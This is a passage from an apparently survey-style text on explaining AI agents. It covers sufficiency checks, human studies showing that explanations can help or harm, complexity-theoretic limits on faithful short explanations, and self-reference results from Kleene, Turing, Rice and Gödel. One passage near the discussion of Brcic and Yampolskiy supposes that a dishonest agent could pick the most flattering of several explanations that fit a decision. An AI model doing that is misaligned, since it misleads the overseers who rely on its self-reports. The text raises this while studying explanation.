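The method does not guarantee that its reasons are sufficient. About one in five of its ImageNet reasons failed when the researchers attacked them, and someone who receives a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of those. A reason that withstands an attack may still be insufficient, because an attack tries only some of the possible changes, while a verifier has to rule out all of them. The attacks also changed each pixel by at most 0.12, so even a perfect score would not show that the reasons hold under larger changes.

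A verifier could restore part of the guarantee. Checking whether a proposed set of pixels is sufficient takes one call to the verifier, while the deletion algorithm needs 784 calls to find a minimal set for a picture of a digit. An agent could output its reason at once, check it afterwards, and mark it as guaranteed if it passes, though the reason might still contain unnecessary pixels. The check would probably take seconds at most for the small networks that label digits or grid cells, but even one exact call may be infeasible for a network of the size used on ImageNet.

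## Studies of what explanations give and cost their readers

The guaranteed explanations of the grid puzzle contained more pixels than most people would want to study. Whether an explanation is usable depends on who reads it, so researchers have to test explanations with people.

Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed a standard for such tests in 1988. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it, a weak learner uses data to improve at a task, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned in a form they can use. NUDGE, which learned readable rules for games, is a strong learner, but its scores don't show whether a person who read its rules would play better.

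Researchers typically measure the effect of explanations by giving one group examples with explanations and another group similar examples without them. Both groups then work on new cases. The effect is the first group's average score minus the second's, and it can be negative.

### Removing and merging details

The full trace of a symbolic program often contains details a reader doesn't need. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested two ways of shortening it. Removal leaves out details that make no difference in any of the given cases. Clustering merges details that have the same effect.

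In their example, a program uses three rules to decide whether a flower has a scent.

1. A flower that grows in water needs water.
2. A flower that grows in mud needs water.
3. A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves.

The program has to classify the first three flowers in the table below. All three have spiky leaves, so removal drops that condition from the third rule. Water and mud both lead to "needs water", so clustering merges the first two rules into one for flowers that grow in "water or mud". The fourth flower is not in the original example.

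| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Head | Full rules | Shortened rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spiky | Water | Larger than leaves | Scent | Scent |
| 2 | Spiky | Mud | Smaller than leaves | No scent | No scent |
| 3 | Spiky | Sand | Larger than leaves | No scent | No scent |
| 4 | Smooth | Water | Larger than leaves | No scent | Scent |

For the first flower, the full explanation is that it has spiky leaves, needs water because it grows in water, and has a head larger than its leaves. The shortened explanation omits the spiky leaves and replaces "grows in water" with "grows in water or mud". It is easier to remember and works equally well for the first three flowers, but it gives the wrong answer for the fourth. A reader who has never been told that the leaves must be spiky has no reason to suspect the mistake. An agent could prevent it by stating the limit, as in "among flowers with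 spiky leaves", or by running both sets of rules on each new flower and restoring the missing condition when they disagree.

Merging water and mud never changes the answer here, because the rules treat the two alike, but it can hide the neural network's mistakes. If the network labels a muddy habitat as water, the full explanation contains the wrong label, and a reader who has the picture can spot it. The merged explanation gives "water or mud", which is true either way. The merged version suits someone who wants to learn the rule, but someone checking the network needs the full one.

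In the experiment, online participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new specimens without any. One group of 19 people saw full explanations. For a cactus, these covered all six of its attributes, such as few spines and a thick stem. The table compares the other three groups with this one, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of explanation had no effect.

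| Explanations | People | Accuracy | Answer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 19 | Higher (*p* = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| Removal | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | 44 | Higher (*p* = 0.016) | Shorter (*p* = 0.018) |

The paper reports 99 participants, but its four groups add up to 97. The overall test for accuracy was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

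Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The best evidence that removal reduces effort is that people who saw both clustering and removal answered faster than those who saw clustering alone (*p* = 0.017). The group that saw only removal was too small to support firm conclusions. The researchers timed people's answers about new specimens, so the times measure how quickly people applied a rule, not how long they took to read and understand it.

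The experiment favoured short explanations in one respect, because the researchers checked all eight specimens of each kind, including the six in the test, to decide which details were irrelevant. No participant therefore met a case like the smooth-leaved flower. The results support shortening explanations when designers know in advance which cases will occur, but the experiment did not measure the harm that shortening can do when they don't.

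### Correct rules that helped and harmed players

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that even a correct explanation can make people worse at a task. They taught people the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different, so that players would be less likely to draw on experience. Two players take turns claiming one of nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

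MIPlain, a symbolic learning program, learned winning strategies, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. The strategies rely on pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories in a winning set and the third is free.

- To win in one move, complete a winning set.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
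- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you one pair, which your opponent has to block, and leaves you able to win in two moves after that.

Participants answered 15 questions, studied nine training examples and then answered 15 more. Everyone saw the right answers during training, but only one group also saw explanations. The main comparison covered 58 people with middling initial scores, 29 in each group. The explanations made no difference to one-move wins and helped with two-move wins (*p* = 0.028). On three-move wins, the group with explanations did worse after training than before (*p* = 0.005).

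Ai and colleagues propose two conditions that an explanation must meet to help, which they call a cognitive window. One is that the rule must be small enough to learn, which they measure by the number of possible rules a learner would have to search. In the Island Game, their formula gives 32ⁿ possibilities for a rule with *n* clauses, which is about a thousand for two clauses, a million for four and 34 billion for seven. Participants' written descriptions of the strategy suggested a limit of about two clauses for people recruited online and four for students. The three-move rule has seven clauses, and they suspect that people learned only part of it and were misled by that partial knowledge.

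The other condition is that applying the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem without it. The rule for a one-move win saves no work because it only restates the goal. With the rule for a two-move win, the player counts pairs, which is easier than imagining every reply the opponent could make.

The window fits these results, but the limits of two and four clauses come from the same experiment. A stronger test would measure people's limits first and then predict which explanations will harm them. The finding of harm also comes from one game. It still shows that a faithful explanation can harm its readers, since these explanations followed the learned rules and the rules were correct.

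### Later teaching experiments

Two later experiments by overlapping teams found less benefit from explanations. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people to merge and sort fruits by weight with a balance scale. Their analysis covered 79 people in four groups. Explanations of merging had no significant effect on scores for either task, but people who learned merging before sorting were better at sorting (*p* = 0.001).

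The researchers had predicted that the explanations wouldn't improve merging, because applying the explained rule takes about as much mental work as merging without it. The lack of a detected benefit agrees with the cognitive window, but with groups of about 20 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues taught people to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives 0.54 bits.

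A symbolic program had learned this strategy as a set of rules. One group of participants learned from feedback alone, another also read language models' explanations of the rules, and a third read short explanations by experts. The 144 people in the analysis then chose tests for circuits, water pipes and searches through ordered lists. In the preregistered analysis, explanations made no significant difference in any of the three tasks (*p* = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

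Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, the experts' explanations led to better choices on circuits than no explanation or the language models' longer explanations. This result is tentative and would need another experiment to confirm it, because it comes from one of several subgroups that the researchers examined afterwards.

These experiments taught people to do a task themselves, whereas someone supervising a robot usually needs to predict or correct its actions. People preferred the robot pipeline's combined explanations, but this preference does not show whether they could have supervised the robot better with them.

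### Better decisions as the test

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging an explanation by the decisions people make with it. One group sees the case and the system's prediction, and a second group also sees the explanation. The explanation's value is the second group's average score minus the first's.

The scoring reflects the stakes of the decision. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease earns one point, an unnecessary biopsy earns nothing, and not doing a biopsy earns half a point whether or not the patient has the disease. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile if the patient is more likely than not to have the disease.

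Suppose 50 of 100 patients have a shadow on their scan, and 35 of these have the disease. Of the 50 without a shadow, only five do. Doctors overlook some of the shadows, and a heatmap helps them notice more.

| Who decides | Biopsies | Cases found | Total points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who ignores the scans | 0 | 0 | 0 + 50 | 0.50 |
| Doctors without the heatmap | 30 | 21 | 21 + 35 | 0.56 |
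| Doctors with the heatmap | 40 | 28 | 28 + 30 | 0.58 |
| An ideal reasoner | 50 | 35 | 35 + 25 | 0.60 |

The heatmap is worth 0.02 points per patient, half of what the doctors could still have gained. The last row also shows that no explanation could raise the average above 0.60, because the scans don't contain enough information. Researchers can estimate this maximum before recruiting anyone. Guo and colleagues found that, on real chest scans scored the same way, someone who used all the information would score about 0.12 higher than someone who ignored it.

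They also prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation. The system computes the explanation from the case and its own prediction, so an ideal reasoner who has both can already work out everything the explanation contains. Explanations help real people by saving them that work. But the proof assumes that the reader has seen everything the system used. A robot's supervisor often hasn't seen its sensor readings, so an explanation that includes them could improve even an ideal reasoner's decisions.

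Guo and colleagues applied their test to two older experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when a heatmap highlighted influential words and by 8 when they saw similar reviews. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. These people had little to gain because their own decisions already reflected nearly all the information the explanations could have provided.

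The second result is more typical. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions people made with help from AI. Most such explanations are of statistical predictions, so a readable symbolic trace might do better. Guo and colleagues also tested explanations of a language model's internal features, but they used another language model in place of human readers, so that result isn't evidence about people.

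### Trust without better judgement

In another condition of the hotel experiment, the heatmap highlighted words at random. Accuracy still rose by 7 points, and the margin of error for this gain overlaps with the margin for the real heatmap's gain. Random highlights contain no information about why the system judged a review to be fake, but they may have made people read more carefully or made the system look more trustworthy.

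When people trust a system more, their accuracy can rise even if their judgement does not improve. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 per cent of the time. People accept its answer in 70 per cent of cases, whether it is right or wrong, so they are right in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent. If a fluent explanation raises acceptance to 85 per cent for right and wrong answers alike, their accuracy rises to 71 per cent, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the system is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same increase in trust lowers their accuracy from 46 to 43 per cent. Researchers who study trust therefore need to report separately how often people accept right and wrong answers.

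Recent experiments offer indirect evidence of this risk. In the 2025 circuit study by Ai and colleagues, three language models rated the machine-written explanations higher than the templates from earlier teaching experiments, but people who read the machine-written ones learned no more than people who had no explanations. This casts doubt on using ratings in place of user tests, including the ratings VERA's developers gave its answers.

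Readers' impressions did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the experiment by Saribatur and colleagues, clustering made people more accurate, but they did not rate the explanations as more useful or feel significantly more confident. Average confidence was 80 out of 100 for right answers and 69 for wrong ones.

Neither study measured trust in a system that sometimes gives wrong advice. More direct evidence comes from an older experiment, cited in the 2022 sorting study by Ai and colleagues, in which people relied too much on a system even when its explanations were inaccurate.

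### From one session to long use

The teaching and classification experiments tested people soon after they had seen a few examples. They can't show whether people still remember a rule a month later, keep reading explanations after the first hundred, or trust an agent less after it has misled them. Volunteers also faced no consequences for a wrong answer about a cactus, whereas a doctor or a robot's operator does face consequences for mistakes.

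Practice could make explanations more useful. An operator who knows an agent well may need only the detail that is unusual that day, and a rule with seven clauses may become manageable over several weeks. Teaching the rule's parts in a sensible order could help, as it did with merging and sorting.

Rare cases also turn up when an agent is used for a long time. If one flower in 10,000 has smooth leaves, a test with eight specimens will almost never include one. An agent that classifies 50 flowers a day will see one about every 200 days, and by then its users may have relied for months on a rule that omits the requirement for spiky leaves.

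## Proofs about how short a faithful explanation can be

The shortened rules for scented flowers were easier to remember than the full ones but gave the wrong answer for a flower with smooth leaves. Two recent papers use a mathematical measure of complexity to prove that an explanation much shorter than the behaviour it describes must lose some accuracy.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A text that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a one-line program can print all two million characters. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern that would make a shorter program possible, so the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the record.

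The definition also applies to an agent treated as a function from inputs to outputs. The agent's complexity is the length of the shortest program that gives its output for every input. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program written in one language can run in another if an interpreter is added. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the length of any working program for the agent is an upper limit.

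The grid agent's rules fit in a few lines. Its network has 400 × 128 = 51,200 connections between the pixels of a cell and the network's layer of neurons, which take up about 1.6 million bits at 32 bits each. A shorter program may exist, but the network is probably most of what makes this agent hard to describe.

### The complexity gap

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that a description much shorter than an agent's complexity must give a wrong output for at least one input, and calls this result the complexity gap. A description that matches the agent's output for every input is itself a program for the agent, because a computer can follow it to work out what the agent will do. It therefore can't be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is the agent's complexity. The result allows a margin of a fixed number of bits.

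A 2,000-character explanation contains 14,000 bits at 7 bits per character, so if an agent has a complexity of a million bits, the explanation must be wrong for some input. The proof doesn't show which inputs it gets wrong, or how many. It might be wrong only about a situation the agent will never meet.

Rao estimates how often explanations fail for agents whose yes-or-no answers are random. He claims that nearly any explanation even slightly shorter than a full table of the answers must be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could store nine tenths of the table, guess the rest, and be wrong for only about 5 per cent of inputs. Rao's counting argument works for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. With 20 yes-or-no features, the table has about a million answers, and an explanation shorter than roughly 189,000 bits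 would almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of inputs. Trained agents are easier to explain, because training relies on patterns that an explanation can also use.

Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. But the proof measures error by the worst case, so it does not rule out an understandable explanation that is wrong in one case in a million, an error rate many regulators might accept.

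### Accepting a small error

Explanations can be shorter if readers accept approximate answers. For example, a robot might choose its speed from its distance to the nearest obstacle and its battery charge, with all three measured from 0 to 1. Rao considers agents whose output changes gradually, meaning that inputs a distance *r* apart produce outputs at most *Lr* apart, for some fixed number *L*.

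One way to explain such a robot is to divide the space of possible inputs into equal cells and list one speed for each cell, the speed the robot would choose at the cell's centre. If there are *d* inputs and each is divided into *m* parts, there are *m*ᵈ cells, and no point in a cell is further than √*d*/(2*m*) from the centre. The listed speed is therefore off by at most *L*√*d*/(2*m*). To keep the error within a tolerance *δ*, the explanation needs

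*m* ≥ *L*√*d*/(2*δ*).

With *L* = 1, two inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives √2/0.2 = 7.07, which rounds up to 8 parts per input. For ten inputs, it gives √10/0.2 = 15.8, which rounds up to 16.

| Inputs | Cells for a tolerance of 0.1 | Cells for a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8² = 64 | 15² = 225 |
| 10 | 16¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion | 32¹⁰ ≈ 1,100 trillion |

A person reading one entry per second would need about a minute for the 64 entries and about 35,000 years for the 1.1 trillion.

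These numbers of cells are always enough, but many agents need far fewer. If the robot always drives at a speed of 0.5, one sentence explains its speed completely, however many inputs it has. If its speed is a weighted sum of ten inputs, eleven numbers are enough. The constant speed is also a counterexample to Rao's claim that short explanations of every gradually changing function have a minimum error, because a constant function counts as gradually changing and its one-sentence explanation has no error.

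Some gradually changing functions need very long explanations. One example is a flat surface with a small bump in each cell, pointing either up or down. With *n* cells there are 2ⁿ such surfaces, and if the bumps are higher than the tolerance, no single description is accurate enough for two of them. There are too few short descriptions to give each surface its own, so some surfaces need long ones. The number of inputs therefore shows how long an explanation may have to be in the worst case, but not for a particular robot.

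Rao also shows that the exponent depends on how many dimensions the inputs really vary in. If a thousand sensor readings always lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10, not 1,000. This allows a far shorter explanation, although the table shows that ten dimensions can still be far too many for a human reader.

### The quadrilemma

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, take into account how difficult the agent's task is. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

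- The agent works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- People can understand its explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

They replace the third condition with the simpler requirement that the explanation be short, because people can't take in an extremely long explanation whatever it contains. They define an explanation as completely faithful if a fixed interpreter program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.

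For an input *x*, an output *y* and a completely faithful explanation *e* of what the agent does with that input, they prove that

−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *b*|*e*| + 2 log₂(*b*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*.

- *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the agent gives to *y*. If *y* is the right output, the first term measures how badly the agent does, in bits. It is 0 if the agent is certain of *y* and 10 if it gives *y* a probability of 1 in 1,024.
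- |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, and *b* is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. The third term is a small charge for marking where the explanation ends.
- *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. Its average over the environment's inputs and right outputs measures how complex the environment is.
- *c* is a negative constant that depends on the interpreter and the programming language, but not on the agent.

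The proof resembles the one for the complexity gap. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the agent's probabilities and use them to build a code that gives likely outputs short codewords, with about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits for *y*. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to reconstruct *y* from *x*, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that outputs *y* given *x*.

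Suppose the right output has a complexity of 100,000 bits and the agent's first term is 20,000 bits. Ignoring *c*, the explanation must supply nearly 80,000 bits, so it must be at least 11,424 characters long, or about 2,000 words. For a much worse agent with a first term of 90,000 bits, 1,425 characters could be enough.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that most applications should give up complete fidelity and explain only the parts that matter, and that AI governance rules should assume explanations are always incomplete. They point out that a language model's weights and code together are a completely faithful explanation of it. For a small model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each, the weights alone take up 56 billion bits. They estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year.

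At the same speed, someone could read the 51,200 weights in the grid agent's network in about three and a half hours and still not know how it recognises a ghost. An explanation can therefore be short enough to read and still be useless.

### From single moves to long plans

Suppose an agent chooses one of five moves. Three bits are enough to name a move, so the complexity of a single move is at most three bits plus a fixed amount. The right-hand side of the inequality also includes a negative constant, so it will usually be below zero, and even an empty explanation will satisfy the inequality. If the agent always goes left in a certain situation, the word "left" meets the definition of complete fidelity because it reproduces the agent's output exactly, but it gives no reason for the move.

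The inequality is more restrictive if the output is a whole game. A thousand moves with five choices each can have a complexity of about 2,300 bits if they follow no pattern. But if a few readable rules are enough to find the right moves, the complexity can't be much more than the length of those rules, however long the game lasts. The environment is then simple by this measure, and the other three conditions can all hold at once.

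The proof also matters more if the explanation must cover what happened inside the agent. Suzuki and Wang note that it still holds when the agent's internal states count as part of its output. On a 25-cell grid, the network's 128 neurons produce 3,200 numbers, or 102,400 bits at 32 bits each. A completely faithful account of them could need up to 14,600 characters, though a few bits are enough to give the route.

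The example with 100,000 bits would fit an agent that writes plans of about 9,000 words, if compression can reduce English to two bits per character. The minimum of 2,000 words is long for an explanation, but anyone who uses the plan has to read 9,000 words anyway. An agent that always gives the same plan for the same request could quote the plan as its completely faithful explanation. The inequality never requires much more than the length of the output. This also applies to global explanations, because Suzuki and Wang derive the global limit from the one for a single input. The complexity gap, however, can set a much higher minimum for a global explanation, because the gap depends on the agent's behaviour as a whole.

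Complex outputs do not always need a long explanation. Suppose the right output is a new record of 10,000 coin tosses each time. The record is complex, but the best possible agent can only give every record the same probability, so the first term of the inequality is also 10,000 bits. "Every record is equally likely" is then a complete explanation of the agent. The inequality requires long explanations only when the right outputs are complex but still predictable. Suzuki and Wang prove that such environments exist with an example in which the right answer is always the same long, patternless string. They acknowledge that probably nobody can compute the complexity of a real environment, and they treat the claim that no short program will match large language models as a hypothesis.

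The constant is a problem for explanations in ordinary English. An interpreter that turns English into exact probabilities would probably be something like a language model, billions of bits long. The constant in the proof subtracts three times the interpreter's length, so the inequality would set no minimum for any plan a person could read. Readers who already know a lot need only short explanations, and the interpreter includes this knowledge. The theorem is more informative about explanations in a simple formal language.

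### Incomplete fidelity and computing time

One of the two limits Suzuki and Wang name is that their work covers only completely faithful explanations, and a slightly less faithful one can be much shorter. Suppose an agent makes a yes-or-no choice and follows a one-sentence rule in all but 10,000 of a million situations. The rule alone is right in 99 per cent of situations. A completely faithful explanation must also list the exceptions, which takes about 81,000 bits, or 11,500 characters, if they follow no pattern.

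The other limit is that Kolmogorov complexity does not count computing time. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every continuation and choosing a move that guarantees the best result. Perfect play therefore has low complexity, but no computer could finish the search, and the program would not help someone understand why the player moved a knight. If an agent learned a game by trial and error in a simulator, its complexity is at most about the combined length of the simulator, the training program and the starting settings. This holds however many weights its network has. Running the training again would reproduce the agent exactly without explaining any of its moves. An explanation that people can use may therefore have to be much longer than these proofs require.

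### Why a short local explanation can be exactly right

The complexity gap guarantees a mistake on some input, but that input can be outside the ones a local explanation covers. On the grid, the five-label explanation of the six-move route holds for all of the roughly 1.1 trillion ways to label the other 20 cells. It is short because it covers only that route and doesn't predict what the agent would do if the three ghosts moved.

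Rao proves that, for explanations of the same complexity, the smallest possible local error is never greater than the smallest possible global error. For the robot with *L* = 1, the speed changes by at most 0.1 when the inputs move a distance of at most 0.1 from their current values. A single number therefore explains its speed in that region to within 0.1, even if the robot has a thousand inputs.

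Rao claims that local explanations stay short in larger neighbourhoods too, because their length grows only with the logarithm of the radius. The proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions and assumes that a short program can return the right value for each one. But the program would have to store those values or compute them from the agent itself, and ten inputs with a radius of 0.5 could produce around 10 million regions. The proof supports the claim only for neighbourhoods small enough that one value covers them.

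Collecting local explanations does not avoid the complexity gap. A collection that gave the agent's exact output for every input would be a program for the agent, so its total length would have to be at least the agent's complexity. An operator can get a short, exact answer to each question but can't expect a small set of such answers to cover everything a complex agent might do.

### Describing formulas in words

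These proofs suggest that larger formulas should need more explanation. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler tested this in *Evolving Explanations* (2026) with symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of data. A language model, Llama 3 8B, described each formula in words, and a second copy of the model, with different instructions, tried to turn the description back into a formula. The description passed if the two formulas' outputs differed by at most 2 per cent of the data's standard deviation on every one of 200 test inputs.

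The first description gave only the overall trend (level 0). If it failed, the researchers asked for each term and the direction of its effect (level 1), then the relative size of the effects (level 2), then curves and interactions (level 3), and finally a full account of every term (level 4). They carried out 50 runs on each of five data sets. The size of a formula is the number of variables, constants and operations in it, so *x*₁ · *x*₂ has size 3.

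| Data | Size of formula | Runs that passed | Median level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #2 (artificial) | 3 | 100% | 1 |
| Polynomial (artificial) | 7 | 88% | 2 |
| Diabetes (real) | 9–13 | 80% | 1 |
| Trigonometric (artificial) | 5–17 | 90% | 1 |
| Friedman #1 (artificial) | 12–17 | 62% | 2 |

Overall, 84 per cent of the runs passed, and 57 per cent had passed by level 1. An average run took about five minutes on an ordinary computer, and each extra level added one to two minutes.

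The correlation between a formula's size and the level it needed was 0.28, so size accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. In four of the five data sets, the level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas, so the language model's inconsistency affected the level more than the formula did. All the formulas were small, and the correlation may understate the effect of size if it excludes runs that failed at every level, which have no "level needed".

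The levels are also a poor measure of length, because they reflect what the researchers asked for rather than how much the model wrote. To reconstruct 3.7*x*₁ + 12.4*x*₂ within the tolerance, the second copy needs both numbers, and a statement that *x*₁ and *x*₂ both raise the result doesn't contain them. When descriptions of formulas like those for diabetes passed at level 1, the model had probably written more than the prompt required. The second copy could also try again at each level, with a hint about the size of its error.

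The method is still a useful fidelity test for the symbolic part of an agent, because it compares a description with the formula rather than with a reader's impression. However, it can pass a faithful description of a bad formula. The trigonometric formulas fitted their data poorly, but 90 per cent of the runs passed. Mayrhuber and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small language model and that the correlation may partly reflect the wording of their prompts. They also leave open whether the descriptions that passed at level 1 would be useful to people who work with the data.

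## Proofs about what an agent cannot know of itself

The limits on length apply to anyone who explains an agent, including an outside analyst. Other proofs concern agents that reason about themselves. Most of these concern predictions or formal proofs, so they have little bearing on explanations of what an agent has already done, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that no agent can explain itself.

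### Programs that contain their own description

One objection to self-explanation is that an agent with a complete description of itself would also need a description of that description, and so on without end. A perfectly detailed map that lies inside the area it covers would likewise have to show a smaller copy of itself.

Programs can avoid the regress. Consider this instruction:

*Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

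Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The quoted text serves first as an instruction and then as text to copy, so it does not need to contain a smaller copy of itself. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own code, called quines.

In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem. It implies that for any computable function *Q*(*p*, *y*) that takes a program's code *p* as one of its inputs, there is a program that computes *Q* with its own code in place of *p*. A program can therefore count its own rules, search them or simulate itself. A working agent can read its code from a file, and the theorem shows that there is no logical barrier to a program using its own code.

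The grid agent's code would include its rules and its network's 51,200 weights, but not the contents of its memory at a given moment, such as the labels of the current grid. The agent can save those contents and examine them later. Its memory will have changed by then, but the saved copy describes the past state, which the agent needs to explain a past decision.

### Knowing the code without knowing the behaviour

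An agent can have its complete code and still not know what the code will do. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) gives the example of a program, less than two dozen lines long, that searches for positive whole numbers with *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, where *n* is greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. The program never stops, because no such numbers exist. Pierre de Fermat claimed this in 1637, but nobody published a proof until Andrew Wiles did in 1995. Until then, someone could have understood every line of the program without knowing whether it would stop.

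The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every program.

### An agent that defies its own predictor

Suppose an agent reaches a fork where it can go left or right. Its engineers have given it a predictor, a program that takes an agent's code and situation and outputs "left" or "right". The agent runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite.

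The agent goes right if the predictor outputs "left" and left if it outputs "right". If the predictor never finishes, the agent waits at the fork forever. The prediction is therefore either wrong or missing.

This argument assumes that the agent can run the predictor on its own code, that it can act against the result, and that the predictor always gives a correct answer. Kleene's theorem guarantees the first assumption, and one line of code satisfies the second. The third must therefore be false, so no predictor can always give a correct answer for every agent that can consult it.

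A faster computer would not help. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the simulated agent runs the predictor, which starts another simulation, and so on. If the predictor has a time limit, it must answer before the simulated agent has chosen.

An outside observer does not have this problem. A second program that the agent can't consult could wait until the predictor outputs "left" and then correctly conclude that the agent will go right. Agents that don't defy predictions are even easier to predict. For example, the grid agent can do a dry run of its search on a new grid and report the route, because it does not use the report to choose a different one.

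The argument does not apply to explanations given after the act. Once the agent has gone right, it can say, "I went right because my predictor's output was 'left' and I do the opposite." The agent can't make this false by changing its behaviour, because the act is over and the explanation was not one of its inputs. The agent can also correctly describe its general policy as doing the opposite of whatever the predictor outputs, but it can't learn from that predictor which way it will go next time.

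When an agent explains itself, producing the explanation takes steps that the explanation does not cover. The agent could explain those steps too, but doing so would take further steps, so some will always remain unexplained. This does not matter to someone who only wants to know why the agent turned right.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) argues that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the whole computation that produced it, or something equivalent. By this standard, an agent that keeps a full trace has a perfect explanation of each past decision. However, the trace may be too long for people to understand, and several simpler explanations may fit the same decision. A dishonest agent could then choose the one that makes it look best. This is a serious problem for self-explanation, but it doesn't arise from self-reference, since an outside analyst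 could also choose a flattering explanation.

The survey also describes proofs by David Wolpert about devices that infer facts about the universe they belong to. The proofs limit what such devices can infer in general, about the past as well as the future. They don't rule out explaining a decision after the act, because they don't show that an agent's record of one particular decision must be wrong or incomplete.

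### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in 1951. His theorem covers behavioural properties, which depend on what a program does and not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose, for example, that a method could tell for any agent whether it will ever enter a cell labelled "ghost". Take any program *P* and build an agent that first runs *P* and then, if *P* finishes, enters a ghost cell. The agent enters the cell only if *P* finishes, so the method would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. If *P* searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, anyone who certifies that the agent will never enter a ghost cell must first prove the theorem.

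The theorem shows that no single method can give the right answer for every program. Methods that sometimes answer "don't know" are still possible, and so are proofs about particular programs. The grid agent's rules extend a path only to safe cells, so a short proof shows that the agent never enters a cell labelled "ghost". Charlesworth cites software that proves some practical operating system programs stop, and other software that proves certain programs don't. Engineers can also write an agent to make such proofs easier.

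Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from reporting how it reached a past decision, because that computation has finished and anyone with the code and the inputs can run it again. A sufficient reason is harder to check, because it guarantees the same decision on every other input that shares the stated features. If the program is arbitrary and the number of possible inputs is unlimited, no general method can check every such guarantee.

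The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so in principle it does not apply to real agents. A machine with *N* bits of memory has at most 2ᴺ states. If it follows fixed rules, receives no new input and runs for more than 2ᴺ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. An outside observer with enough time and memory can therefore work out everything it will do.

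The search may still take far too long. One kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, has so many possible states that their number is 2,467 digits long. The grid agent can receive about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ different sets of labels, and testing a million per second would take about 36 years. Testing every possible picture of the grid would take vastly longer. The work can grow exponentially even for verifiers, so the obstacle for a finite agent is the amount of computation required.

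An agent usually can't run this kind of search on itself within its own memory, because a counter up to 2ᴺ would fill all *N* bits and leave no room for the simulation. The search would need a larger computer, or a shortcut based on how the agent's program works.

### Gödel's second theorem

Some agents reach conclusions by proving them in a formal system, a set of axioms and rules explicit enough that a program can check every proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Peano arithmetic is the standard system for reasoning about whole numbers.

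Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems apply to formal systems that include Peano arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check (Charlesworth, 2019, *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*). If such a system is consistent, there is a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove (the first theorem), and it cannot prove its own consistency (the second).

Gödel assigned numbers to statements and proofs, so that a system about numbers could also express facts about its own proofs. He then constructed a statement *G* that means "this system has no proof of *G*". The second theorem follows in three steps:

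1. If the system proved *G*, it could also prove that a proof of *G* exists, which contradicts *G*. A consistent system therefore has no proof of *G*.
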